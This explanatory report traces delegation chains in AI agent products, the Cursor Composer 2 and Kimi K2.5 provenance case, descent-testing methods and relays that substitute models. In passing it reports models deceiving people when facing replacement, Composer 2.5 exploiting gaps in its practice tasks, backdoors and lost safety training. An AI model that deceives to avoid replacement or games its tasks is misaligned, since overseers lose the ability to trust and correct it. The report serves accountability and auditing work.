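# Delegation chains in AI agent products, and how much of them users can inspect

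## The parties between a user and a model

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, calling on other programs as needed. Besides returning text as a chatbot does, it can send emails, change files or make payments. Few companies build every part of an agent themselves. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Nearly all of them relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. Only the large AI companies and the Chinese developers ran models of their own.

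A request to an agent usually passes through several parties. The delegation chain is the ordered list of those parties, from the end user to whoever performs the last step. The end user is the person who gives the task and relies on the result, but did not build or configure the system.

A hypothetical office manager tells the bookkeeping agent in her accounting software to pay a supplier's invoice if it matches the purchase order, and to ask her first if the sum is above 5,000 euros. She receives no question, and a few minutes later the agent reports that it has paid 6,200 euros.

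### From the deployer to the base model

Her request first reaches the deployer, the company that configures the agent and offers it to end users. The deployer places a system prompt, a set of instructions she usually cannot see, before her message. *Position is Power* (2025) describes a ranking of such instructions in which the model developer's take precedence over the deployer's, and the deployer's over the user's. Her 5,000-euro limit therefore ranks lowest, and an instruction from the developer or the deployer can override it.

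The next party is the harness, the software around the model that assembles its context, runs the tool calls and determines when to stop. The context is everything the model receives for one step, whoever wrote it. The model only turns that text into more text, which *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) writes as *y* = LM(*c*), where *c* is the context and *y* is the output. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes how the harness works as a loop in the company's coding agent. The harness builds the user's input into a longer set of instructions for the model. If the model's output calls for a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again.

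"Harness" has no settled definition, as *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) points out. Some writers use "scaffold" for what developers assemble beforehand and "harness" for the program that executes it. That paper uses "harness" for both, because the program keeps rebuilding the prepared parts while it runs. The wider sense is more useful here. According to *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), a harness update can change which tools an agent has, how it manages context and when it stops, even if the model stays the same. Users therefore can't identify an agent by its model's name alone.

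For larger tasks, the harness may run more than one agent. One agent, the orchestrator, divides the task and gives each part to a subagent, which usually starts with a fresh context. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, each subagent has its own system prompt, tools and permissions. According to Anthropic's documentation, only the subagent's final message returns to the parent agent, not its intermediate tool calls. Passing work between agents through a written brief or summary is called a handoff.

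A tool is a program that an agent can call, such as a search in the order archive or a connection to the bank. The tool's results are added to the agent's context as text. Tools often belong to someone other than the company that makes the agent. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined, 20 support the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting outside tools, and none of the companies had more than limited control over what happens in those tools.

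Whenever the orchestrator or the subagent needs its model, the harness sends out a context, which may pass through a relay. A relay, also called a router, gateway or reseller, is a third-party service that receives requests for a model and forwards them to a host, the company whose computers run the model. Relays belong to the broad class of intermediaries that *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes as firms whose specialised services, such as monitoring or deployment, fit between the existing providers of data, models and infrastructure. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) treats hosting as a role separate from developing the infrastructure or using it, and notes that a firm can be its own host with a machine on its own premises.

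The fine-tune and the base model are at the far end of the chain. A base model, also called a foundation model, is a large general-purpose model that others build on. A fine-tune is a model made by training a base model further for a narrower purpose. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) gives the example of two firms that trained OpenAI's models on their own legal data and now sell the results as assistants for attorneys. A request runs once, through the base model's parameters as altered or supplemented by the further training, rather than through each model in turn.

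One company may fill several of these roles. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) observe in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* that OpenAI is a research laboratory, a model provider and the deployer of a chatbot. In documentation cited by *What makes a harness a harness* (2026), Anthropic calls Claude Code the harness and Claude the model inside it. The roles can also be divided among several parties. According to Staufer and colleagues, HubSpot, a seller of business software, controls the orchestration of its Breeze agents, while its customers configure the agents and OpenAI supplies the models.

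Cen and colleagues found about 9,700 organisations in public documents. They prefer the term "network" because companies supply one another in both directions. A delegation chain is one path through that network. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) points out that each actor controls some components but may not see the others, let alone the whole.

For the office manager's invoice, the path might look like this.

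| Party | In the example | Receives | Adds | Passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End user | The office manager | The supplier's invoice | The matching condition and the 5,000-euro limit | Her request, to the product |
| Deployer | The accounting-software company | Her request | A system prompt, a choice of model and tools, default permissions | Request and instructions, to the harness |
| Harness | The program around the model | Request, instructions, tool results | Selection and order of the text, rules for stopping | Contexts to the model, calls to the tools |
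| Orchestrator | The agent in charge of the whole task | A context with her request in it | A plan and a brief | The brief to the subagent, the final report to her |
| Subagent | The agent that checks and pays | The brief and its own system prompt | A judgement that invoice and order match | A payment instruction to the bank tool, a summary to the orchestrator |
| Tool | The order archive and the bank connection | A query or a payment instruction | Order data, or the transfer itself | A result in text, to the subagent |
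| Relay | A forwarding service | Each context, with the name of a model | A choice of host | The context to the host, the output back |
| Host | A cloud company | The context | Computing power and the settings of the running model | The output, to the relay |
| Fine-tune | A bookkeeping model from a specialist firm | The context | What it learned from accounting data | The output, to the host |
| Base model | A general model from a large developer | The context, as part of the fine-tune | General knowledge and command of language | Its share of the same output |

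A single task goes through the rows from relay to base model many times, once for each step the orchestrator or the subagent takes.

### What delegation hands over

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, defines intelligent delegation as a sequence of decisions about who does what that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability, so splitting up work is not enough on its own. The definition also requires clear roles and boundaries, clear intent, and some means of establishing trust between the parties. It excludes tasks simple enough for an ordinary subroutine. That would rule out fetching an order number, but probably not judging whether an invoice matches an order.

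In the office manager's case, authority is the power to draw on the company's account, responsibility is the duty to check the invoice properly, and accountability is having to answer for it if the check goes wrong. A person who delegates to a colleague normally hands over all three. Software can hand over the task and the bank access without settling who answers for the outcome, and Tomašev and colleagues say that current methods mostly fail to account for these matters.

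Any delegation raises what economists call the principal-agent problem. A principal gives a task to an agent who knows things the principal does not and may want something different. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) illustrates this with a gold mine. A good find is worth $2,000 and a bad one $500, and hard work raises the chance of a good find from one third to two thirds. The owner cannot see how hard the miner works. On a fixed wage, which falls to zero in this simplified model, the miner does not work hard, and the owner's expected profit is ⅓ × $2,000 + ⅔ × $500 = $1,000. A $100 bonus for a good find makes hard work worthwhile for the miner and raises the owner's expected profit to ⅔ × $1,900 + ⅓ × $500, or about $1,433. Agency loss is the shortfall between what the principal intended and the actual result.

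The miner's effort is a hidden action. A related problem is hidden information, as when the seller of a used car knows about a fault and the buyer does not. Rauba and colleagues find that the conditions for both exist between a supervising agent and its subagents. A subagent has read material that the supervisor has not. Its behavior is hard to predict from the model's parameters, and it usually returns its answer without most of its reasoning steps. The supervisor could require subagents to return everything, but that would fill its limited context and remove much of the benefit of delegating.

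Researchers disagree about whether AI agents also have goals of their own. Rauba and colleagues think they do, citing experiments in which models facing replacement deceived people. Tomašev and colleagues are more cautious. They say that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, though laboratory tests have produced something like one, and that an agent can also go wrong because its designers gave it an imperfect objective.

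This dispute matters less for the invoice than one might expect. Rauba and colleagues hold that unequal information does no harm by itself as long as the agents report truthfully and share the principal's aim, but that seems too generous. A subagent whose instructions left out the 5,000-euro limit could pay 6,200 euros and report the payment truthfully, with no aim except to do the job.

Such a subagent would also have had little reason to question its instructions, since paying a supplier's invoice violates no hard prohibition. Tomašev and colleagues borrow a term from the study of human organisations, the "zone of indifference", which is the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without critical thought. They argue that safety training and system instructions set the boundaries of this zone in current AI systems, and that a model complies with any instruction that doesn't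 violate a hard prohibition.

Both problems grow with the length of the chain. Suppose A delegates to B, and B passes part of the work to C. A often has no contract with C and no direct view of it, so A must rely on B's account of what C did. Each further link adds a layer of reporting between the person who gave the task and the work itself. If B slightly misreads the task, C receives the error as an ordinary instruction, well inside C's zone of indifference, and acts on it.

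As a remedy, Tomašev and colleagues propose friction, meaning that agents should recognise an ambiguous request and check with the delegator or a human before acting. The 5,000-euro limit that the office manager set is friction of this kind. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that people who receive too many requests for confirmation start to approve them without reading them. Human overseers therefore have a zone of indifference too.

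### Six questions about 6,200 euros

Very different events could have led to the agent's one-line report. The orchestrator may have left the limit out of its brief. The deployer's system prompt may allow larger payments to known suppliers. An authorized colleague may have approved the sum. The report may even be false, and no money has moved. To find out what happened, the office manager might ask six questions.

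1. Which model answered? The name on the product does not settle this, because the deployer, the relay and the host each have a part in the choice.
2. What instructions did others add to hers? The deployer's system prompt is the obvious place to look, but the harness and the tools contribute text as well.
3. What did the orchestrator tell the subagent, and was the 5,000-euro limit in it?
4. Where did the facts come from? The figure of 6,200 may stem from the invoice, from the order, or from a model's misreading of either.
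5. Who authorised the payment?
6. Who answers for it, if it was wrong? Tomašev and colleagues would have liability run back along the contracts, from A to B and from B to C, with "liability firebreaks" at which one party takes on everything further down.

### Trace, explanation, provenance and proof

Vendors and users tend to treat four things as interchangeable when they look for answers to such questions. One is the trace, the stored record of an agent's messages, tool calls and results. For the invoice, a full trace would contain the brief, the search in the order archive and the call to the bank, which would answer much of the third question. A trace of the orchestrator alone might contain only the brief it sent and the summary it received.

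When the office manager asks the agent why it paid, the model composes an explanation on the spot. Rauba and colleagues point out that such an explanation is typically an account after the fact, which the principal cannot check against the reasoning that led to the decision. A longer chain makes this problem worse. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) examines a company that must explain its system's predictions but cannot probe the upstream models it depends on. The company has to build its explanation from the ones its suppliers provide, which makes it less accurate.

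Provenance means where an output came from: which model, instructions, data and parties produced it. A trace may record that a tool returned a figure without recording who maintains the tool. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, therefore want a register that links every component to the party that developed, deployed or maintains it. Checking the components one at a time is not enough, they argue, because parts that each pass a safety review can still break a rule in combination. To apportion responsibility they define a party's causal contribution as

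κ(*p*, ω, τ) = Pr[ω | τ] − Pr[ω | τ₋ₚ]

where ω is the harm, τ the actual course of events, and τ₋ₚ the same course with the relevant decisions of party *p* neutralised. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the unapproved payment had a probability of 90 per cent given the brief as it stood, and would have had one of 10 per cent with the limit written into it. The contribution of whoever is responsible for the orchestrator's brief is then 0.8. Responsibility also requires that this party could reasonably have foreseen the harm. Hu and colleagues call κ a theoretical anchor rather than something one can observe directly, and investigators would have to estimate it from traces and replays. Its practical use is to make plain what a quarrel between deployer, relay and model developer would have to establish.

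Proof of authorisation is evidence that someone entitled to permit this payment did so. None of the other three provides it. A model may itself have written a line in the trace that reads "user approved", and a completed bank transfer shows only that the agent held valid credentials. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when an outsider tricks it into misusing its valid credentials. Partly for that reason, Tomašev and colleagues recommend that every handoff narrow the permission to what the subtask needs. If the subagent's permission had carried a cap of 5,000 euros, the bank connection would have rejected the payment, whatever instructions the brief contained.

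## Base models and fine-tunes behind a product name

The office manager's first question was which model answered. It was a specialist firm's fine-tune of another developer's base model. Adapting an existing model usually costs far less than training a new one, so many firms start from a base model with open weights. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine how a model turns input into output. When a developer publishes them, anyone who accepts the licence can download the model, retrain it and sell the result under a new name.

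### How one model becomes another

A base model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. Continued pretraining resumes that process with narrower material. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, describes an example in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). The company started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese firm Moonshot AI. The model has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for any one token. Cursor continued its training mostly on code, at first in sequences of about 32,000 tokens and later of up to 256,000. Continued pretraining changes what a model has learned, while the architecture and usually the token vocabulary stay the same.

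Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce desired answers to example requests. It usually changes the form of the output more than the model's underlying knowledge. Cursor used only a short phase of it, on selected coding tasks.

Reinforcement learning works without a model answer. The model attempts a task, a scoring procedure rates the attempt, and training makes well-rated behaviour more likely. Cursor had the model make several attempts at each coding problem in a close copy of its real harness, and then updated all the parameters. It rewarded good coding style as well as correct code, and penalised the model for leaving items on its to-do lists unfinished. It also added a penalty for effort:

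C(*x*) = ((1 + *kx*)^(1−*q*) − 1) / (*k*(1 − *q*))

Here *x* is a weighted total of tokens, tool calls and turns, and *k* and *q* set the shape of the curve. The penalty for one more unit of effort is (1 + *kx*)^(−*q*). With invented values of *k* = 1 and *q* = 0.5, it falls from 1 at the start of a task to 0.1 when *x* reaches 99. The model therefore learns to be quick on easy tasks and to take longer over hard ones. Cursor trained this preference into the parameters, so a user would not find it even by reading every instruction in the context.

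An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that a developer trains without changing the base model, so removing the adapter restores the base model exactly. In the common low-rank form, a weight matrix *W* becomes *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are narrow matrices. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns and the narrow side of *B* and *A* is 8, *B* and *A* together have 65,536 parameters, compared with about 16.8 million in *W*.

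Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can have a different architecture and share no parameters with the teacher. Teacher and student can also be the same model under different conditions. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how the company corrected a model that tried to call a nonexistent tool. At that point in the context, Cursor inserted a hint listing the available tools, recorded how the hint changed the model's probabilities for the next tokens, and trained the model to produce similar probabilities without the hint.

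Quantisation stores a model's parameters with fewer bits and uses no new training data. Storing 1.04 trillion parameters takes about 2.1 terabytes at 16 bits each and about 0.5 terabytes, plus some scaling factors, at 4 bits. The rounding can change individual answers. Cursor ran part of Composer 2's training in a 4-bit format so that the model in training would match the deployed one. A host can also quantise a model on its own initiative, which bears on whether it serves the model it names.

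### What a fine-tune inherits

Ordinary fine-tuning leaves much of the base model's behaviour in place. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) compared the outputs of more than 600 models from the public repository Hugging Face. Among models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, the derived model agreed with its true parent more often than with any other model in 93 per cent of cases. Among smaller models, the figure was 89 per cent.

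If so many habits survive, faults probably do too. A base model may have a bias, a weakness to certain manipulative prompts, or a backdoor (a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave). Nikolić and colleagues argue that an organisation that discovers such a fault has to find every model descended from the faulty one so that it can withdraw or retrain them. But their experiments measured general similarity, not whether particular faults survive, so each descendant would still need its own test.

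Safety training can be lost during fine-tuning. A model learns to refuse dangerous requests through training, and this habit is stored in the same parameters that a fine-tuner adjusts. Training that rewards only finished tasks does nothing to preserve the habit and can unintentionally weaken it. Cursor published only coding scores when it launched Composer 2, so customers could not learn from them how much of Kimi's safety training remained.

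Further training also produces faults that were absent or milder in the base model. While training Composer 2, Cursor noticed the model starting to write long chains of reasoning in code comments, or to use only the terminal instead of its other tools. The company added rewards to correct such habits. Composer 2.5 learned to exploit gaps in its practice tasks. In one task, it had to rebuild a feature that Cursor had removed from a program. It found a leftover cache file and decoded it to recover the deleted function's signature, which specifies how other code calls the function.

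How much Composer 2 improves on its base model, Kimi K2.5, depends on the test. On CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' work, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 and Composer 2 scored 61.3. On Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work, the scores were 47.3 and 61.7. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of software repairs, Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1 in Cursor's harness and Composer 2 scored 73.7. Moonshot's own figure for Kimi K2.5 on that test was 73.0, which would leave a gain of only 0.7 points.

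### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

Customers did not learn of this relationship from the launch. Cursor had also been reticent about the origins of the first Composer when it released that model in October 2025. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison noticed that Cursor had not said in its description whether it had trained the model from scratch or started from someone else's. He found Cursor researcher Sasha Rush's answers on that point evasive.

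Cursor launched Composer 2 on 19 March 2026. In *Introducing Composer 2* (2026), Cursor credited the improvement to its "first continued pretraining run", which it said gave it a far stronger base for reinforcement learning. Readers could easily assume that the base was Cursor's own work. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) confirmed a few days later that the post had not mentioned Kimi. Cursor afterwards added a reference to the technical report, but still did not name the base model in the post's text.

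A user called Fynn found the connection within hours, according to VentureBeat. Fynn sent Cursor's traffic through a debugging proxy, a program on the user's computer that displays messages as it forwards them. One outgoing request contained a model identifier that ended in "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for the previous model, Composer 1.5, and soon blocked it for Composer 2.

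Fynn concluded that Composer 2 was "just Kimi K2.5 with RL". Fynn was right about the base but missed the continued pretraining, which the identifier did not reveal. The identifier was also only a label that Cursor could have changed at any time, so it was not solid evidence until Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, confirmed that the model had started from an open-source base. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, called it "a miss" not to have mentioned Kimi from the start and promised to do so for the next model.

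Robinson also said that only "~1/4 of the compute spent on the final model came from the base", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) reports this as a quarter of the *pretraining*, which is incorrect because his figure also covers reinforcement learning. The same article credits Kimi employees with the discovery, whereas VentureBeat credits Fynn.

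By Robinson's figure, Cursor used about three times as much compute on Composer 2 as Moonshot had used on the base. Composer 2.5 starts from the same checkpoint, and Cursor claims that 85 per cent of its compute went into Cursor's own additional training, which would be nearly six times the base's compute. Both figures come from Cursor, and neither measures how much of the finished model's ability or behaviour comes from Kimi, because a behaviour can change with a little training or persist through a lot of it.

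Moonshot responded on 20 March in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced. It congratulated Cursor and said it was proud to see Kimi K2.5 "provide the foundation". It added that Cursor accessed the model through Fireworks AI, a model-hosting company, under an authorised commercial partnership. According to the technical report, Fireworks also ran the model's practice attempts during reinforcement learning. At least three companies therefore had a part in a model that customers knew under one company's name.

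A company authorised to use a model may still have to credit its maker. The Kimi K2.5 licence, as quoted by a reader in the discussion thread *Kimi Released Kimi K2.5, Open-Source Visual SOTA-Agentic Model*, requires some commercial products to "prominently display" the name Kimi K2.5 on their user interface. The requirement applies to products with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, including products that use a derivative of the model. Moonshot AI had put the same clause, with the name Kimi K2, into the licence of an earlier model.

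The Indian Express cites reports that Cursor's annualised revenue exceeds $2 billion, or about $167 million a month, which is more than eight times the threshold. VentureBeat therefore suggested that Cursor may not have met the licence's attribution requirement at first. The partnership may also have had separate terms that replaced the public licence, and The Decoder reports that the commercial licence ran through Fireworks. Moonshot's statement does not mention attribution, so the question remains open.

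Moonshot has since tightened its terms. Willison (2026) reports in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the licence for Moonshot's July 2026 model requires large businesses that sell access to models to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. The threshold is $20 million in revenue over twelve months. Moonshot then knows who is using its model, but end users may still not know.

Cursor became more open about its base model. The Composer 2 technical report, published the same month as the model, named Kimi K2.5, as did Rush's post introducing the report, *A technical report on Composer 2*. The launch post for Composer 2.5, published on 18 May 2026, stated near the top that the model used the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint as Composer 2. Cursor repeated this in its user forum. Cursor has disclosed the base model and the training methods, but not the data it added, according to *Cursor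 Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter The Batch.

Later, The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* reported that Cursor was training its next model from scratch, without an open-source base. Customers would have to take the company's word for that too, unless outsiders can test whether one model was built from another.

### Testing descent from a model's answers

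Nikolić and colleagues developed such a test for someone who can send prompts to a model but cannot see its weights or training data. Suppose a startup sells model *g* as its own work, and a tester suspects that it is a fine-tune of model *f*. The tester draws a set of short random prompts and leaves out those with an obvious continuation. Almost any model would complete "Merry" with "Christmas", so agreement on that prompt would not show that *g* came from *f*.

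The tester sends the same *T* prompts to both models and compares only the first token of each answer. To remove the effect of chance, the tester takes each model's most probable token, which may require asking several times. The similarity μ is the share of prompts on which the two tokens match:

μ = (1/*T*) Σⱼ 1[*f*(*x*ⱼ) = *g*(*x*ⱼ)]

The term in brackets counts as 1 if the models agree on prompt *x*ⱼ and as 0 if they do not.

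Unrelated models also agree on some prompts, so no fixed value of μ proves descent. The tester therefore needs a baseline from control models, which should resemble *f* in purpose and ability but must not be ancestors of *g*. The tester calculates each control model's similarity to *g*, called μᵢ. If *f* is a French-language model for writing Python code, good controls would be other French models and other Python models.

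A statistical test then has to rule out the possibility that any control model is at least as close to *g* as *f* is. Suppose *f* agrees with *g* on 40 per cent of prompts, and the closest control agrees with *g* on 30 per cent. With 100 prompts, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 7 per cent of the time, above the usual limit of 5 per cent. With 1,000 prompts, the probability falls to about one in 700,000.

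Running many comparisons raises the risk that one of them succeeds by luck. Nikolić and colleagues correct for this with the Holm-Bonferroni method, which sorts the *m* probabilities from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/*m*, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. The test declares *g* a descendant of *f* only if every comparison passes. When the tester has no specific parent to test, the procedure first picks the model most similar to *g* from all candidates and controls. If that model is a control, the procedure finds no parent among the candidates. Otherwise, the model must pass the comparison with every other model.

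With 3,000 prompts per model, 90 to 95 per cent of the test's positive results were correct (its precision), and it found 80 to 90 per cent of real descendants (its recall). More prompts raised recall but lowered precision, because the test also picked up faint similarities between models that were not parent and child. Among the smaller models, going from 500 to 2,000 prompts raised recall from 56 to 77 per cent and lowered precision from 95 to 92 per cent.

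Precision depended heavily on the choice of controls. With only four controls drawn at random, it fell to 55 per cent for the larger models and to less than 10 per cent for the smaller ones, which included many specialised medical and coding models. Two independent medical models may give similar answers because both were trained on medical data. Without other medical models as controls, that similarity looks like evidence that one model was derived from the other.

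The measure μ is also the same in both directions, so a tester cannot tell from a high value alone whether one model is the other's parent, child or sibling. The tester needs other evidence, such as release dates, to know which model came first.

Composer 2 would be a hard case for the test. It has about 260 times as many parameters as the largest models in the experiments. Nikolić and colleagues assume that customising a model takes far less compute than training one from scratch, but Cursor says customising Composer 2's base model took three times the compute used to train that base. The researchers expect the test to miss some derived models after such heavy retraining. They also left out developers who disguise a model's outputs, for instance by adding noise.

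Access would be another obstacle, because Cursor offers Composer through its own product, where the harness adds a system message, tool descriptions and information about recent files to each prompt. A tester could not easily send the bare text that the method requires, and the added text might change the first token. The number of prompts is a smaller problem. Nikolić and colleagues cut it from 3,000 to 500 with little loss of accuracy by choosing prompts on which the known models disagree most. Even 500 prompts can be expensive, though, since the researchers mention one model that can cost more than a dollar per query.

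### Comparing the weights

Someone who has the weights of both models can compare them directly. A fine-tune begins as an exact copy of its base, and training then shifts the numbers, usually by small amounts. One simple measure of alignment between two corresponding weight matrices *W* and *W*′ is the cosine similarity:

cos(*W*, *W*′) = ⟨*W*, *W*′⟩ / (‖*W*‖ ‖*W*′‖)

The numerator multiplies the matrices entry by entry and adds up the products, and the denominator corrects for their size. A lightly fine-tuned model will score close to 1 against its base. Two models that started from different random numbers will usually score close to 0, even if they have the same architecture and give similar answers. Comparing weights is therefore better than comparing answers for telling descent from a shared subject. A matching architecture alone is a much weaker clue. Composer 2.5 has the same total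 and active parameter counts as Kimi K2.5, but unrelated developers can choose the same design.

A developer can try to hide a model's origin by reordering its internal units along with their connections. The outputs stay the same, but comparing the weights entry by entry no longer finds a match. A more robust signature uses properties that reordering doesn't change, such as a matrix's singular values, which describe how strongly it stretches its inputs in different directions. Comparing weights doesn't work after distillation into a new architecture, because the student model never contained the teacher's parameters. Any remaining resemblance would be in the models' answers.

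An investigator who has the weights of many models can also try to reconstruct a family tree by linking each model to the one whose weights are closest. The distance between two models doesn't show which is the parent, so the investigator also needs dates or other evidence. If an ancestor is missing from the set, two siblings can look like parent and child.

### Who can check

Each kind of evidence requires different access, and in the case of Composer the people who rely on the product have the least.

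| Evidence | What the investigator needs | Who has it for Composer |
|---|---|---|
| The maker's statement | The published document | Anyone, once Cursor had named Kimi |
| Identifier in network traffic | A proxy, and a product that lets it read the traffic | Skilled users, until Cursor blocked it |
| Comparison of answers | Hundreds or thousands of bare prompts, the suspected base, suitable controls | Cursor and Fireworks; outsiders only with direct access to the model |
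| Comparison of weights | The parameters of both models | Cursor and Fireworks, since Kimi's are public |

Fireworks is in the table because it received the updated weights throughout training. Moonshot has the most interest in knowing where its model ends up, but it has only one of the two sets of weights needed for a comparison. It could ask Fireworks or Cursor for help, but an end user has no such relationship with either company.

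End users and deployers therefore depend mostly on what the maker chooses to write. Makers usually put this information in the model card, a document that accompanies a published model and describes its purpose, training and limits. On Hugging Face, a developer can name the base model in the card, but the entry is optional and is the developer's own claim. Researchers have the same problem. Nikolić and colleagues rate the recorded parentage in their larger collection of models as less well verified than in the smaller one, so some of their test's apparent errors may be errors in the records. A product such as the office manager's bookkeeping agent may not come with a model card.

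## Hosts and relays that serve the model

Model cards and launch posts describe a model as its maker trained it. Whether the office manager's request reaches that model depends on the host that runs it and on any relay in between. Deployers use relays because one account gives them access to models from many developers, often at a lower price and sometimes in countries where the developer does not sell. End users usually don't make this choice and may never learn of the relay.

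### What a relay can read and change

A relay accepts requests through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format for requesting a service from another program. According to Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) in *What the Middleman Delivers*, a request contains a model name, messages and instructions, tool permissions, and output settings. The relay returns the answer, a model name, and the number of tokens it will charge for.

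Encryption hides a request from anyone who taps a connection, but the relay's operator can still read the invoice, the system prompt and everything the bank tool has returned. The usual protocol, TLS, protects a single connection between two computers. The harness has one encrypted connection to the relay, and the relay opens another to the host. Between the two, the relay decrypts the request, partly because it has to read the model's name to know where to send it.

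The operator can also change any of it. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, point out that no provider enforces a cryptographic check on the integrity of messages between the customer's software and the model. If the bookkeeping model returned an instruction to pay 6,200 euros to the supplier's account, a relay could put in a different account number, and the harness would pass the altered instruction to the bank. A relay could also delete the 5,000-euro limit from a message on its way to the model. Tampering would be harder with attested relays, which run in protected hardware that the customer's software can check before it sends anything, but ordinary relays do not offer that check.

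Some changes are part of a relay's normal work. It may convert a request from one developer's format to another's, or reuse a stored answer when a question is repeated. A relay may also buy access from another relay, so one request can pass through several companies, each able to read and edit it.

### Substitution, quantisation and fallback

Model substitution means serving a different or degraded model from the one named to the customer. In full substitution, another model answers every request. In partial substitution it answers only some of them. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, call this dilution and describe the customer's answers as a mixture:

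*Q* = (1 − ε)*P* + ε*R*

*P* stands for the named model's answers, *R* for the substitute's, and ε for the share of requests sent to the substitute. With ε = 0.1, the relay saves money by sending one request in ten to the substitute, and the named model answers the rest.

Quantisation is harder to classify because the host still runs the named model, but with rounded parameters. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) include some 8-bit and 4-bit versions among the legitimate ways to serve a model, and they designed their test to tolerate them. But Zhang, Zhang and Qin count differences caused by quantisation as genuine deviations that an audit should be able to find. A customer who has been told about the rounding and pays less for it has little reason to complain. If the host doesn't disclose the rounding and the answers get worse, the customer has received a degraded model under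 the full model's name.

A fallback is a switch to another model, disclosed by the provider. A provider's terms might say that a second model takes over when the first is overloaded or when a request triggers a safety filter. Wu and colleagues regard a fallback that the user has accepted as normal operation, since it may be part of the service the customer bought. But the customer here is the deployer, the accounting-software company. It may have agreed to the fallback in its contract, while the office manager sees the same product name whichever model answers.

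A statistical test can't distinguish fallback from partial substitution, so the tester has to read the provider's terms to tell which is happening. If only requests about computer viruses trigger the filter, a test with harmless questions will never reach the second model.

### Answers that differ from the official model's

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies what it calls shadow APIs. These services resell access to commercial models through their own credentials, get around the developers' regional restrictions, and do not document where they send requests. The researchers began with the published code of papers from two 2024 conferences. Of 92 projects that called a language model through an API, 21 used at least one shadow API. The researchers then searched GitHub for the same addresses and eventually found 17 services and 187 papers that relied on them.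 Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and four of the 17 had closed by the time the researchers wrote the paper.

Between September and December 2025, they tested eight models on each of three services, making 24 endpoints (the addresses at which a service offers a particular model). They used a fingerprinting program called LLMmap, which sends chosen questions and finds the known model whose answers are closest. At 11 endpoints, or 46 per cent, the closest model was not the advertised one. Three more endpoints matched the advertised model, but at an unusually large distance.

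Some of these mismatches would hurt a customer more than others. Two services answered requests for Gemini 2.0 Flash with what looked like the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5 at two services matched GLM-4-9B, an open-weight model with only 9 billion parameters, but that identification is doubtful. On a test of competition mathematics, the two endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5, much closer than a model of that size should come. Their distances from GLM-4-9B were also large, at 20.9 and 23.5, while the official GPT-5 had a distance of 13.1 from its own fingerprint. LLMmap reports the nearest model in its database, which may not include the real one.

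Zhang and colleagues also tested LLMmap on six endpoints whose true models they knew. It wrongly flagged endpoints serving the advertised model in 3 per cent of decisions and missed substitutes in 5 per cent. But the substitutes were all models LLMmap could identify, so these error rates are weak evidence of how it would perform on unfamiliar ones.

A service can also run the right model badly. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint test at all three services, but its accuracy on a medical examination was about 37 per cent at each of them, compared with 84 per cent at the official API. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services had turned off or reduced the reasoning the model writes before answering, which would save money without changing the fingerprint. They could not confirm this from outside.

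In October 2026, Wu and colleagues ran a later comparison on 20 relays that offered OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 or both. For each model, they chose 25 questions that the official version usually answered correctly and at least two of three cheaper models usually got wrong. They asked each relay and the official API every question five times, and flagged a relay if its accuracy differed from the official API's by more than chance would readily explain.

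They flagged 7 of the 10 relays that charged less than the official price, and 2 of the 10 that charged the same or more. If price made no difference, a gap at least this wide would turn up in about 7 per cent of samples (*p* = 0.07), so the evidence for a link with price is suggestive at best. The flagged relays also varied a good deal. At one of them, Claude Opus 5 answered 41 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 100 per cent at the official API. Another was flagged for scoring 93.6 per cent, compared with 99.2 per cent at the official API.

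The sample was also not random. It leaves out relays that take only cryptocurrency, ask for large deposits or have no English interface, and the researchers enlarged it after a pilot with four low-price relays. The earlier study of shadow APIs found no link between price and loss of accuracy, but it covered only 24 endpoints at three services, too few to rule one out. A deployer can't safely use price to judge whether a relay serves the genuine model.

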